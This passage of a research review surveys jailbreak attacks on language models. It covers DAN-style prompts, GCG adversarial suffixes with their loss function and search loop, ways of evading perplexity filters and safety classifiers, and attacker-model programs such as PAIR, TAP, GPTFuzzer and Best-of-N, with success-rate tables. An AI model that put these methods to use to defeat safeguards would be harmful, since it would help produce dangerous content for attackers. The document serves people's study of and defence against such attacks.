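Some novices invented an approach that was not in the researchers' collection, in which the user claims to need the story to protect someone from harm. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer. Most experts imitated known jailbreaks and often reused names such as DAN. The novices' prompts were more varied, perhaps because they had fewer examples to copy.

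Experts still did better overall. They more often got detailed answers and succeeded in several ways, while some novices failed every time. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed a modest one.

The experiment shows that someone with no jailbreaking experience could succeed in 2023, but the task was easy. Writing a fake news story requires no specialist knowledge, and GPT-3.5 was less resistant than GPT-4. Few participants rated their knowledge at eight or more out of ten, so the "experts" may not have been comparable to the people Inie and colleagues interviewed.

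One participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless question to the forbidden one. Yu and colleagues tried this briefly, but the model began refusing partway through. Someone Inie and colleagues interviewed had used gradual escalation successfully, and Crescendo later turned it into a systematic attack.

Another participant had ChatGPT revise a jailbreak repeatedly in response to the target's answers. Yu and colleagues then automated this kind of loop. One model reworded a failed prompt, a second scored the target's response for harm, and the program repeated this up to 100 times. The program started from 766 prompts that had failed in the user study and got 729 (95%) to work. The 37 that still failed were simple requests of one or two sentences.

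The 95% is the share of weak prompts that the program could turn into working jailbreaks. All 766 prompts asked for the same fake story, so the figure does not cover a range of harmful requests.

### How long a shared prompt lasted

The oldest of the five prompts that worked so well on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for more than 240 days. A prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues also tested their collection on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% in March and 67.1% in June. On the November version it fell to 10.3%, and the success rate of the best prompt from the large clusters fell from nearly 100% to 48%.

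Without a jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6% of the questions, almost exactly the same share as before. But when the researchers attached a jailbreak that had stopped working, it refused even to give the sum of 1 and 1. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

OpenAI seems to have blocked well-known jailbreak prompts more thoroughly than the methods behind them, relying heavily on the prompts' wording. Random typos in a tenth of the words raised the best prompt's success rate to 86%, although that took about three tries on average. Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

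The DAN prompts show a similar pattern at an earlier date. When Liu and colleagues ran four versions, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while versions 7.0, 8.6 and 9.0 each succeeded in at least 196. A quarter of the attempts used questions that ChatGPT never refused, so DAN 5.0 worked on only 43 of the other 150. Liu and colleagues attribute its lower success rate to OpenAI's efforts to block the older versions. Nobody had tested DAN 5.0 the same way when it was new, so the later prompts may also have been better.

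The interviews suggest that some prompts stopped working much sooner. During the study, participants saw attacks that worked one week fail the next. Inie and colleagues observed that specific techniques went out of date faster than the broader strategies behind them. One professional could not think of a model his team had failed to break.

A public prompt's failure is weak evidence that a model is robust, because the model's developer could have read the same forum. Selection can also make prompts look more effective than they are. Yu and colleagues left out prompts with negative votes, which excluded many of the failures.

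A prompt's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. A sample of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters had an average success rate of 64.4% on the March version, only four points below prompts from the 11 large clusters. Prompts in the large clusters did circulate for longer, 208 days on average compared with 42, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this was because people kept sharing the ones that worked.

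### From forums to websites, and private channels

Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from websites, chiefly FlowGPT. Users there had begun to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, so visitors no longer had to copy a prompt into ChatGPT, and Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these services.

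The choice of sources may partly explain this shift. Three of the six Discord servers yielded no jailbreaks after September, and their members could have moved to servers that the researchers were not watching. Some people also hid their prompts. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because its posters had asked others not to share it publicly, where developers might notice it. Inie and colleagues had found much more openness a few months earlier.

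Discord was still an important source of jailbreaks in 2025. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked across online communities first appeared there. Success rates were far below those of 2023, at 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Prompts from Discord worked more often against Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%). The tests differ too much to measure the decline exactly, but on these figures a jailbreak copied from a forum rarely worked by 2025.

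A second 2025 study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, examined what people type into chatbots rather than the prompts they choose to publish. It found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The models' replies had also become less toxic over time. The paper infers that human ingenuity in jailbreaking has reached a practical limit while defences continue to improve.

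Neither finding shows an upper limit on how well jailbreaks can work. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues invented simple disguises that worked well, so an attack need not be complex. Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a model can give dangerous instructions politely.

The paper also argues that academic research may now be the only source of truly novel and complex jailbreaks, which would make publishing one riskier because it could spread quickly among people who would not have found it themselves. This argument assumes that the data includes the most skilled amateurs, but the Discord users who kept their prompts private had good reason to stay out of it.

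## Adversarial suffixes found by gradient search

In July 2023, when most shared jailbreaks still came from Reddit and Discord, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of about 20 tokens, after it. Most of the string looks like gibberish that nobody would think of typing.

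### Earlier attacks on image and text models

Researchers had known for about a decade that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel an image. They call such inputs adversarial examples, and some of them also work on models other than the one the attacker used. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, but a token of text can only be swapped for another or left alone.

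Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings that cause a chosen error on any input. They used the gradient to estimate which token swaps would help, then tried the most promising ones. In one case, adding a single word made a model label as contradictions 99% of the sentence pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. A string optimised on a small version of GPT-2 also made a larger version produce racist text.

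Such methods had little success against chat models trained to refuse. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), published a month before GCG, examined whether the models were robust or the attacks too weak. It proposed testing the attacks on cases where a brute-force search had already found a string that worked. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both this paper and the GCG paper, which showed that stronger attacks were possible.

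### What the program optimises

GCG needs a score that shows whether one suffix is slightly better than another. Counting harmful answers would give almost every early suffix a score of zero, so Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model opens its response with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Wei and colleagues had asked for such an opening in plain English, whereas GCG searches for any text that makes one likely.

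Let x be the request, s the suffix and t₁, …, t_H the tokens of the desired opening. The program minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

If a suffix raises the probability of the opening from one in a million to one in two, the loss falls from 13.8 to 0.7. To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over several requests, each with its own opening, and over several models. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on all the requests so far.

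An opening that restates the request is a better target than "Sure" alone because it keeps the model on topic. A suffix could make "Sure" likely with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. A complete harmful answer would also be a poor target, because it would fit only one request and many other answers would serve the attacker equally well. A model can still agree in its first sentence and refuse in its second, so a low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak.

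### The search loop and its cost

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different 20-token suffixes. A search that changes one token at a time still has 640,000 possible swaps at each step, too many to test.

GCG uses the gradient to narrow down the possible token swaps. One calculation estimates how much the loss would change from placing each token in the vocabulary at each position in the suffix. GCG shortlists the best 256 tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps in total. The estimates are rough because replacing a whole token is a large change, so GCG picks 512 of the shortlisted swaps at random and runs the model on each to get its actual loss. It keeps the best of the 512, even if the loss is slightly higher than before, and repeats the process.

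An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way, but at each step it chooses one position and tests swaps only there. GCG compares swaps across all positions with the same amount of computation.

GCG usually runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations for one request on one model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, give 513,000 evaluations for two models, which is consistent with this figure if each step's gradient calculation counts as one more evaluation. A universal suffix for 25 requests could take up to 6.4 million evaluations per model, though the actual number is lower because the program adds the requests gradually. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image model.

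Anyone who can rent a good graphics processor can still afford this kind of search. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection and ran it on a small open model for 800 steps of 256 candidates each. A run took about an hour and a half for a single task and about 22 hours for a string meant to work on 18 tasks. The attacker runs the search once and can then reuse the string.

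### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues built a test set, AdvBench, with 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. They attacked Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat with both methods and got these success rates, in per cent:

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 25 | 88 | 3 | 57 |
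| A separate suffix for each request | 95 | 99 | 45 | 56 |
| One suffix for 25 requests | 96 | 100 | 36 | 88 |
| The same suffix on 100 new requests | 98 | 98 | 35 | 84 |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that the older method did almost as well as GCG on harmful requests. GCG's advantage was much clearer on Llama 2, where a single suffix worked on 84% of requests not used in the search. That suffix also did better than suffixes tailored to individual requests. One possible reason is that a search over 25 requests gets more information at each step and uses more computation.

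Parts of some suffixes were readable. One included an instruction to begin with "Sure", a technique people were already using in jailbreaks they wrote by hand. The search had arrived at it by swapping tokens.

### Transfer to commercial models

To attack closed models, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests. The "any suffix" column counts a request as a success if at least one of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked. The results were, in per cent:

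| Model | Plain request | Request to begin with "Sure, here's" | Best Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

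Elsewhere the paper gives 53.6% as the highest rate for GPT-4. The test on PaLM 2 was also lenient, since a suffix had eight chances to work on each request.

Nobody had shown this kind of transfer before with automatically generated jailbreaks, but success rates varied widely between models. The attack worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but only about eight of the 388 to Claude 2. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

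Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's responses may explain part of the pattern, since attacks on image models transfer especially well when one model has learned from another's outputs. Claude's chat interface also seemed to run a filter that blocked some requests before the model answered. Zou and colleagues warned that the lower rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 therefore did not prove that newer models were more robust.

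Longer searches did not always help. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, then began to fall because the suffix was becoming too specialised to the open models used in the search. The loss on those open models did not rise again.

One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. To get a harmful answer from Claude 2, the team first had it play a handwritten word game. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publication and expected the published examples to stop working.

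### Later tests of transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They optimised three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had produced transferable suffixes in the original study. They also used more varied requests and replaced the original judge, which checked for certain phrases, with a model trained to recognise harmful content.

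The suffixes did not raise the average success rate on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained these models on comparisons between answers (preference training). Models that had only learned to imitate good answers were much easier to jailbreak. Even suffixes optimised on one size of Llama 2 failed on the other size.

The searches were also unreliable. Two of three suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B and 13B together got no harmful answers from either model. Three optimised on the 13B model alone raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points. A single successful run can therefore give a misleading impression of how well GCG works.

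Meade and colleagues did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. Preference training alone cannot explain which models resist, since GPT-3.5 had it too. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's responses fits this result better. The researchers put little weight on their tests of closed models, because OpenAI could have patched the models or added filters without saying so.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studies why some suffixes transfer. The researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four small open models and examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction". Earlier work had shown that pushing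 a model's activations along this direction makes it refuse harmless requests, and pushing them the other way makes it accept harmful ones.

Suffixes transferred best to other requests when they pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Requests that started out less aligned with that direction were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests did little to predict whether a suffix would transfer between them, and some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. This suggests that attackers do better to develop suffixes on a well-defended model, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

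The newest test, by Hofer and colleagues, used much stronger targets. They took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others. The strings succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen3 models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test measured prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, but it gave no evidence that suffixes found on a small open model are still an easy way to attack the leading closed ones.

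### Filters that catch improbable text

A weakness of gibberish suffixes is that ordinary users rarely type anything like them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)). A perplexity of 50 means that each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

Jain and colleagues tested a filter that flagged any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request. Across five open models, no more than 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes got through. A second version, which checked the text in windows of ten tokens, caught them all. But the two filters flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively. The researchers considered that too many to block outright and suggested sending flagged prompts for further checks.

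Jain and colleagues then adapted the attack by adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss. With a small weight on this term, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. A larger weight made the suffixes useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten worked better. The shorter suffixes succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% got past the windowed filter. GCG could not easily make a string both readable and effective, but Jain and colleagues noted that a better search program might.

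*AutoDAN* (2023) used gradients to find readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, while the median for real user prompts was 126. A filter strict enough to catch those suffixes would block more than half of normal prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against instructions injected into emails. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced gibberish and poorly against one that produced readable text. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a different kind of language model to guide the search toward coherent prompts, and reports that perplexity filters and safety classifiers both catch its prompts less often than those from other methods.

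Perplexity filters are therefore a good defence against the original GCG attack but a weak one against attackers who know about the filter.

### A handwritten template with random search

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with a method that needs no gradients. They wrote a template by hand that lists rules for the model, and tested each rule by checking whether it made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to begin its response with "Sure". They searched manually, but used a numerical score, which the makers of DAN never had.

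The program then refined a 25-token suffix. At each step it changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if "Sure" became more likely. A run lasted up to 10,000 steps, far fewer evaluations than GCG's 256,000, and usually one run was enough. The success rates on 50 requests, in per cent, show how much the search added:

| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
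| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not needed |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 96 |
| GPT-4o (revised template) | 72 | 100 |
| R2D2 (different template) | 90 | 100 |

The template was useless on Llama 3 8B without the search. The original template failed completely on GPT-4o, and searching from it helped little, so the team had to write another. The developers of a model called R2D2 had trained it to resist GCG. The usual template with a search had a success rate of only 12% on R2D2, but a handwritten prompt containing an example of a harmful answer reached 90% without a search. R2D2's training had apparently taught it to resist the familiar format of a request followed by a suffix, so a person could get around it by choosing another format.

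Claude's interface did not provide word probabilities, so the researchers combined the template with a suffix found on GPT-4. With several attempts per request, this worked on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none of those to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The Sonnet rates are much higher than GCG's on Claude 2, but the template may have contributed more than the suffix.

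### RAILS and the search without gradients

The gradient may matter less to GCG than the name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's shortlist with randomly chosen tokens, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 25% for the gradient version. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) reached a similar conclusion for jailbreaks in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. Their program, RAILS, makes random token swaps and keeps the best of 1,024 candidates at each step. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients or handwritten template.

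The simplest form of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2 7B, and GCG succeeded on 45% with the same number of evaluations, a difference within the margin of error. The full version of RAILS reached 80% in that comparison and 90% with its best settings.

Most of the improvement came from how RAILS chooses among the suffixes it has already tried. Because a low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak, RAILS saves every candidate, takes 50 with low losses and 50 from different stages of the search, and checks which of these 100 produce harmful responses. It then uses up to 20 of the successful ones in the final attack. The simple version and GCG each had only one suffix, so part of the gain comes from having more chances to succeed.

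RAILS also got past a perplexity filter more often than GCG. Nurlanov and colleagues set a strict threshold that would block 5% of real user prompts. With this filter in place, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG. The filter stopped more than half of the RAILS attacks that would otherwise have worked, but it was no longer close to a complete defence.

Because RAILS doesn't use gradients, it can easily search on several models that divide text into tokens differently, which is difficult for GCG. Its suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 83% of requests and to Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51%, compared with 54% and 13% for GCG. On GPT-4 Turbo the rates were closer, at 22% for RAILS and 20% for GCG. The 22% came from a different set of source models than the other two RAILS results, and the set used for those reached only 12% on GPT-4 Turbo. All the RAILS percentages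 are consistent with a test of 41 requests, in which case 22% and 12% represent nine and five successes.

The target models were old by January 2026. They included the open models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, and the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Nurlanov and colleagues also did not test separate safety classifiers on inputs or outputs. Their results show that random search can match or beat gradient search, but are little evidence of how either would do against the best-defended models of 2026.

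AI agents have since begun to improve the search programs. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 existing attack methods and had them write, test and revise new ones. The best new method succeeded against an open safety classifier from OpenAI on 80% of harmful requests it had not trained on, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The program had access to the classifier's weights. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning older ideas, and the agents did much worse when they started with only GCG.

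## Language models that write jailbreaks for other models

Programs that find adversarial suffixes need the target's weights or output probabilities, and most of the strings they produce are gibberish. A language model can instead write attacks in ordinary sentences and revise them based on the target's answers, with no more access than any user has.

### Gopher against itself

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to write questions for a chatbot that ran on the same model. The researchers gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had 500,000 questions. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive text, classified the chatbot's replies. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in all, drew an offensive reply.

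These were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the chatbot followed a written description of how to behave but had no training in refusal, and nearly all the questions were inoffensive. But the team improved the attacker in ways that later programs also use. They showed it successful questions as examples, fine-tuned it on its own successes, and used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever the chatbot's reply looked offensive.

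Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to more than 40% but made the questions less varied. Asking people what they would do if they were invisible worked well, and 78% of the attacker's questions came to contain the word "invisible". To limit this repetition, the researchers minimised αK + (1 − α)R, where R is the reinforcement learning loss and K measures how far the attacker has drifted from its starting point. The success rate of more than 40% was achieved with α at 0.3. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set that paid workers had written to provoke chatbots.

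However, 36% of the workers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and programs find different failures and that testers should use both.

### PAIR: an attacker, a target and a judge

In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to models trained to refuse, using a program called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker model receives a harmful objective and instructions to pursue it through role play, logical argument or appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, which the program sends to the target, and a judge checks whether the response is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker receives the prompt, the response and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to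 improve, and then writes a new prompt. The target receives only the newest prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges per request, with up to three attempts in each, so it sends at most 90 queries. The researchers chose many short exchanges because most successes came on the first or second attempt. In very long exchanges, the attacker kept repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success therefore comes from starting over many times, and refinement matters less than one would expect from the program's name.

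They tested it on 100 harmful requests, with an open model called Mixtral as the attacker. For comparison, they also tried ten of the most successful templates from Jailbreak Chat. The success rates are in per cent:

| Target | PAIR | PAIR's queries per success | Average Jailbreak Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 10.0 | 56 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 | 33.0 | 20 |
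| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | none succeeded | 0 |

The last column shows the average for one fixed template, whereas PAIR could try up to 90 prompts written for each request. But the templates were the best of a large collection. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not necessarily fair.

The "twenty queries" in the title is an average that leaves out requests on which PAIR failed, each of which used up all 90 queries. With those included, PAIR used about 22 queries per jailbreak on Vicuna but about 120 on GPT-4, still far fewer than the 256,000 evaluations of a GCG run. An attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on an expensive graphics processor.

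The judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta. On 100 test responses, it missed 47% of what human annotators considered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the rest. The team preferred it to GPT-4, which matched the human labels more often but produced more false positives. False positives could still accumulate over 90 attempts, but Llama Guard seems to have rarely flagged plain refusals, since it flagged none of the roughly 9,000 responses from Claude 2.1. PAIR's real success rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the table shows.

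Readable jailbreaks also transferred fairly well to other models. Of the jailbreaks PAIR found on GPT-4, 71% worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini, but almost none worked on Llama 2 or the Claude models. The jailbreaks PAIR found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes found on Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the GCG suffixes did slightly better, at 57% compared with 52% for PAIR. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but cut PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

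Stronger models were sometimes worse attackers. When attacking Vicuna, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of requests, fewer than Mixtral or even Vicuna itself, which succeeded on 78%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was hindered by its safety training and by trouble keeping to the required output format.

### TAP: branching and pruning

Each of PAIR's exchanges follows a single line of attempts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a program that searches a branching tree of attempts instead. At each step, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it is working on. An evaluator model deletes those that have strayed from the original request, which saves queries. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten best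 prompts and branches again, for up to ten rounds.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both programs on 50 requests with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator:

| Target | TAP, % | TAP, average queries | PAIR, % | PAIR, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98 | 11.8 | 94 | 14.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 96 | 12.4 | 81 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 16.2 | 78 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.8 | 60 | 39.6 |
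| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 | 22.5 | 44 | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76 | 23.1 | 56 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 116.2 | 24 | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 66.4 | 0 | 60.0 |

On the OpenAI models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer queries. The result on Claude 3 Opus is less clear, because TAP used twice as many queries as PAIR. PAIR seems to have had a limit of 60 queries in this test (it used exactly 60 on Llama 2, where it always failed), so it might have caught up a little with a higher one.

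Mehrotra and colleagues tested the parts of TAP by removing one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without the deletion of off-topic prompts, the success rate fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, so off-topic prompts can take the place of useful ones.

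The team then put Llama Guard behind each target to replace harmful responses with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 and 80% to GPT-4 Turbo. Its search treats a blocked response as a failure and keeps looking for a prompt that gets past both the model and the classifier. But branching did not make the jailbreaks more likely to work on other models. Of 42 jailbreaks that TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, but only six on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2.

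### Programs that start from human jailbreaks

PAIR and TAP start with a bare request, while other programs start with jailbreaks people already wrote and search for versions that work better.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program thousands of altered inputs to make it crash. It starts with a pool of templates from the internet, each with a slot for a harmful question. It picks a template, uses a language model to change it, inserts a question and sends the prompt to the target model. If a judge model classifies the response as a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool.

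Choosing the template is the difficult part, because the program should favour those that have worked without neglecting the others. One rule that the team tried gives each template the score

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is its average success so far, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The second term is large for templates that the program has rarely tried. This rule found good templates quickly but could get stuck on descendants of an early success, so the researchers replaced it with a tree search that spreads its choices more widely.

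GPTFuzzer succeeded more than 90% of the time against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from templates that had failed. The team also reports that templates made on other models succeeded 61% of the time on Google's Bard and 90% on Claude 2. These figures do not show that mutation works better than PAIR, which never succeeded on Claude 2.1, because the tests used different questions, judges and model versions. The GPTFuzzer results do suggest that blocking a known template does not block its variants. In the team's example, a template that no longer worked on an updated GPT-3.5 worked again once they put new text in front of it.

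Two programs are called *AutoDAN*. One is the gradient method for finding readable suffixes. The other, by Xiaogeng Liu and three co-authors, uses a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It starts with one handwritten prompt in the style of DAN, which a language model rewrites to make a varied population. A prompt's fitness is the log-probability that the target will begin its answer by agreeing, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. The program keeps the fittest prompts unchanged. It picks parents from the rest, with better odds for fitter prompts, then swaps sentences between them and has the language model reword the results.

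The search also works on single words. The program scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. It stops when the target's answer no longer contains any phrase from a list of common refusals. According to Liu and his co-authors, starting from a handwritten prompt eliminates most of the search and keeps the text fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Unlike GPTFuzzer, the program needs the target's output probabilities.

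Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, used human material from outside the jailbreaking community. They listed persuasion techniques from decades of social science and had a model use them to rewrite harmful requests. With ten tries per request, this worked more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 2 had resisted nearly all the prompts PAIR and TAP wrote, so safety training that stops one kind of readable attack may not stop another. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) finds that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them.

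*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted jailbreak tactics from logs of ordinary users' conversations with chatbots and used a model to combine several tactics in each new prompt. Many of those users had never posted a jailbreak on a forum, so the method can find tactics missing from the prompt collections.

### Best-of-N: many random changes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* uses no attacker model. Its program shuffles letters within words, capitalises some at random and alters others, then sends the result and repeats until a judge classes a response as a success. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, this worked on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These crude changes mostly just give the target a slightly different input each time, and a model that nearly always refuses a request will occasionally answer it.

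The paper's power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), describes how the share of successful requests grows with the number of attempts N. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the success rate. An attack that works on 1% of requests at the first attempt would reach 10% after ten attempts, 32% after 100, 56% after 1,000 and 75% after 10,000. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the rate would climb much faster, so the power law fits a set of requests in which some are much harder than others.

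Repetition also helps model-written attacks succeed. *AB jailbreaking* describes a program in which one model writes several versions of each request, another filters them, and an optimiser adds a suffix. Against five older open models, the program succeeded on an average of 93% of requests, but only 55.7% of the individual versions worked.

### Jailbreak Mimicry and its human baseline

An attacker can also learn from finished jailbreaks and then write a new one in a single attempt. Ntais (2025), in *Jailbreak Mimicry*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 529 pairs of a harmful request and a story-like reframing that had worked. The main target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On 200 new requests, with one prompt each, the success rates were:

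| Method | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.5 |
| Reframing by Llama 3 8B without training | 12.0 |
| "Human experts" | 45.2 |
| Trained attacker | 81.0 |

No people took part in the comparison in the third row, whose baseline Ntais describes as manually written jailbreaks from the literature. The trained attacker had learned from prompts that worked on GPT-OSS-20B, whereas the people who wrote older published jailbreaks had no chance to revise them for that model. Ntais doesn't say which prompts were used or how many tries each request got. The 45.2% rate can't come from one try at each of the 200 requests, because 45.2% of 200 is 90.4, which isn't a whole number.

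The training data suggests that a person who could revise his prompts did much better than 45.2%. Ntais wrote the first versions of the reframings by hand, tested them on GPT-OSS-20B and revised those that failed up to three times. The data started with 320 requests from AdvBench, and the final total of 529 implies that he eventually found a working reframing for every one. However, these were not the 200 test requests, and he could see the target's answers as he worked.

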